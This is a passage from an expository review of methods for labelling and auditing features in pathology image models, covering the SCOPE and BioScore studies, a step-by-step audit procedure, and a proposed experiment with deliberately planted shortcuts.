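Lazard and colleagues also repeated the test with two other image-and-text models, and the results give a reason for caution. Classifiers built on all three models worked well, with AUCs above 0.86, but the descriptions scored 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22. The classifiers may have relied on different signs, or the two lower-scoring models may have been worse at matching words to tissue, which is the explanation Lazard and colleagues favour.

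SCOPE still needs experts, but for different work. Pathologists named the structures in the videos, edited the references and checked a sample of the language model's marking, which agreed well with theirs (a correlation of 0.87 over 47 descriptions). A pathologist also reviewed the errors, the most common of which was using a term that doesn't apply to the organ concerned.

Lazard and colleagues also applied SCOPE to 26 molecular tasks, most of which have no known visible signs. One description, of head and neck tumours caused by a virus, mentions a pattern like that of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Parts of the description fit earlier studies of these tumours. Identifying those parts takes a pathologist, and the others still need to be tested on new patients.

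### BioScore and gene activity

*A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) replaces experts' visual judgment with measurements of gene activity. Its benchmark, BioScore, uses tissue slices for which a machine has recorded both the stained image and the positions of individual gene transcripts, the RNA copies that show which genes are active. For example, activity of the genes MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1 indicates plasma cells. The researchers mapped 52 cell types this way.

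They trained a sparse autoencoder for each of 11 image models and sorted its features into 3,000 groups. For each type of cell, they looked for the group whose activity best followed the map. A good match also had to be specific, so they scored group $g$ for cell type $s$ as

$$Q(g,s) = \rho(g,s) - 3\,U(g,s),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the group and the map, and $U$ measures how much the group follows other types of cell.

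Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with the plasma cell map, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the B cell map. If the group followed only plasma cells, it would have a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with B cells. If its actual correlation with B cells is 0.5, the excess is 0.2. $U$ is a kind of average of these excesses over the other cell types. If $U$ were 0.05, the group would score 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45.

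The eight pathology models scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and the three models trained on everyday images between 0.214 and 0.232. This is good evidence that specialist models learn concepts from their field, because the matches didn't depend on a pathologist recognising anything. The difference was largest for the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, where the average correlation was 0.57 for pathology models and 0.09 for the others. But the models trained on everyday images tracked T cells, fat cells and ovarian cancer cells about as well as the pathology models. None of the 11 models was untrained, so it's unclear how much of the lower scores comes from colour and texture alone.

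Vilars and colleagues still relied on expert knowledge. Biologists had published the lists of genes, and a pathologist checked that the maps made sense on the stained images. The measurements can also be ambiguous. A set of genes meant to mark the lining of body cavities turned out to track ovarian cancer, so the researchers used the cancer's gene sets instead.

BioScore can only check what can be identified from gene measurements. The researchers couldn't score liver cells or fibroblasts because the machine hadn't measured their main marker genes. BioScore also can't score gland shape or ink, since neither is a type of cell. It examines the image model rather than a classifier built on it, so a high score doesn't show that any diagnosis depends on the cells in question.

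Gene activity could be very useful for testing labels. If a pathologist labels a feature "plasma cells" and a lay person labels it "small purple dots", researchers could use gene activity to find new tiles that contain plasma cells and check whether the feature activates on them. They wouldn't need to ask another pathologist, who might share the first one's mistake.

### A procedure for labelling in an audit

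These studies, together with the research on expertise, suggest an order of work that would protect an audit from most of the known errors:

1. **Choose the features before anyone sees them.** The set should include the features with the most influence on the model's output, a random sample of the rest, and some features from an untrained copy of the network. The labellers shouldn't know which are which.
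2. **Name each feature before learning the outcome.** The labellers shouldn't know the diagnoses of the patients or whether the feature pushes the model towards "cancer". DeGrave and colleagues hid this information from their dermatologists. A pathologist who knows that a feature raises the cancer score will tend to look for cancer in the tiles.
3. **Label independently.** At least two domain experts and one generalist should each write a label before they see anyone else's, including a language model's. They can discuss the labels afterwards, as Lang's panel did, but the original versions should stay on record.
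4. **Allow "no name".** Labellers should also be able to answer that they see a common pattern but have no word for it, or that they see several patterns. Someone who confidently names most of the untrained network's features is probably too quick to name the others as well.
5. **Test the labels, then ablate the features.** Each label should predict activity on new inputs, including lookalikes. The auditors then compare the effect of ablating the feature with that of ablating other, equally active features.
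6. **Decide what is acceptable last.** Only now does a domain expert say whether the model ought to rely on what the feature detects.

Sun and colleagues found that three of the ten most influential features in their prostate cancer classifier responded to blur or to the edges of the tissue. They set the unwanted features to zero and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy stayed at 91.6%, so it could evidently do without them. But the retrained classifier's accuracy doesn't show how much the original depended on blur. To find that out, auditors have to remove the features without retraining. Other features may carry some of the same information, so it's also worth blurring a few sharp slides and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

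Small audits could shorten this procedure. If the only aim is to find obvious shortcuts, generalists could label the features and send a domain expert only the influential ones that they couldn't name or that failed the tests. This would save money, but it would miss any shortcut that the generalists described accurately without recognising it as a shortcut.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that compares labellers should use a model with known shortcuts, planted by the researchers. They could build four lung cancer classifiers on the same pathology model and train one on ordinary slides. In the training slides for each of the other three, cancer would nearly always appear with a different cue: a line of marker ink, a slight blur, or macrophages full of carbon. Earlier studies found features for all three cues in pathology models. Before comparing labellers, the researchers would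 confirm that each of those three classifiers had learned its cue by testing it on slides where the cue appears only in healthy tissue.

Ten pathologists, ten lay people, ten interpretability researchers and several language models would then label the same features, using the procedure above. New groups of pathologists and lay people would use the labels to predict which new tiles activate each feature. Finally, the labellers would see the ablation results for all four classifiers and say which features shouldn't influence a diagnosis. This task matters because an audit ends in a decision, and a group could write better labels without making better decisions.

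The number of features determines how small a difference the study can detect. Suppose the gap between two groups' accuracy varies from feature to feature with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. About 125 features would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of five points. If the groups were equally good, about 140 features would give the same chance of showing that they differ by less than five points. If labelling a feature took as long as one of DeGrave's pairs, about a minute and a half, 140 features would take each person three and a half hours.

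The researchers should publish in advance what each result would mean:

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Pathologists' labels predict at least five points better than the rest, even when lay people read them | Having experts write the labels |
| Pathologists' labels predict better only when pathologists read them | Expert labels for expert readers, with a glossary for everyone else |
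| All groups' labels predict about equally well, but mainly pathologists object to the carbon | Having generalists write the labels and experts judge them |
| All groups' labels predict about equally well, and all groups object to all three cues | Audits for shortcuts without domain experts |
| Language models' labels predict as well as pathologists' labels | Automated labelling, with experts checking a sample |
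| Interpretability researchers' labels predict best | Teaching labellers about networks before teaching them about tissue |

The classifier trained on ordinary slides would show how often each group raises a false alarm. Pathologists might object to more features than the other groups because they have firmer ideas about what a diagnosis should be based on. If they objected to the carbon in every classifier, including those that hardly use it, they would be applying a general rule about carbon rather than detecting a fault in a particular model.

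A result from lung tissue might not apply elsewhere. Lay people can see black specks in a tile, but they may notice no patterns in a protein sequence or a chess position. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a chess network, using club players and grandmasters in place of lay people and pathologists. Chess positions are easy to generate, and a program can check many labels, such as "the king has castled", without an expert.
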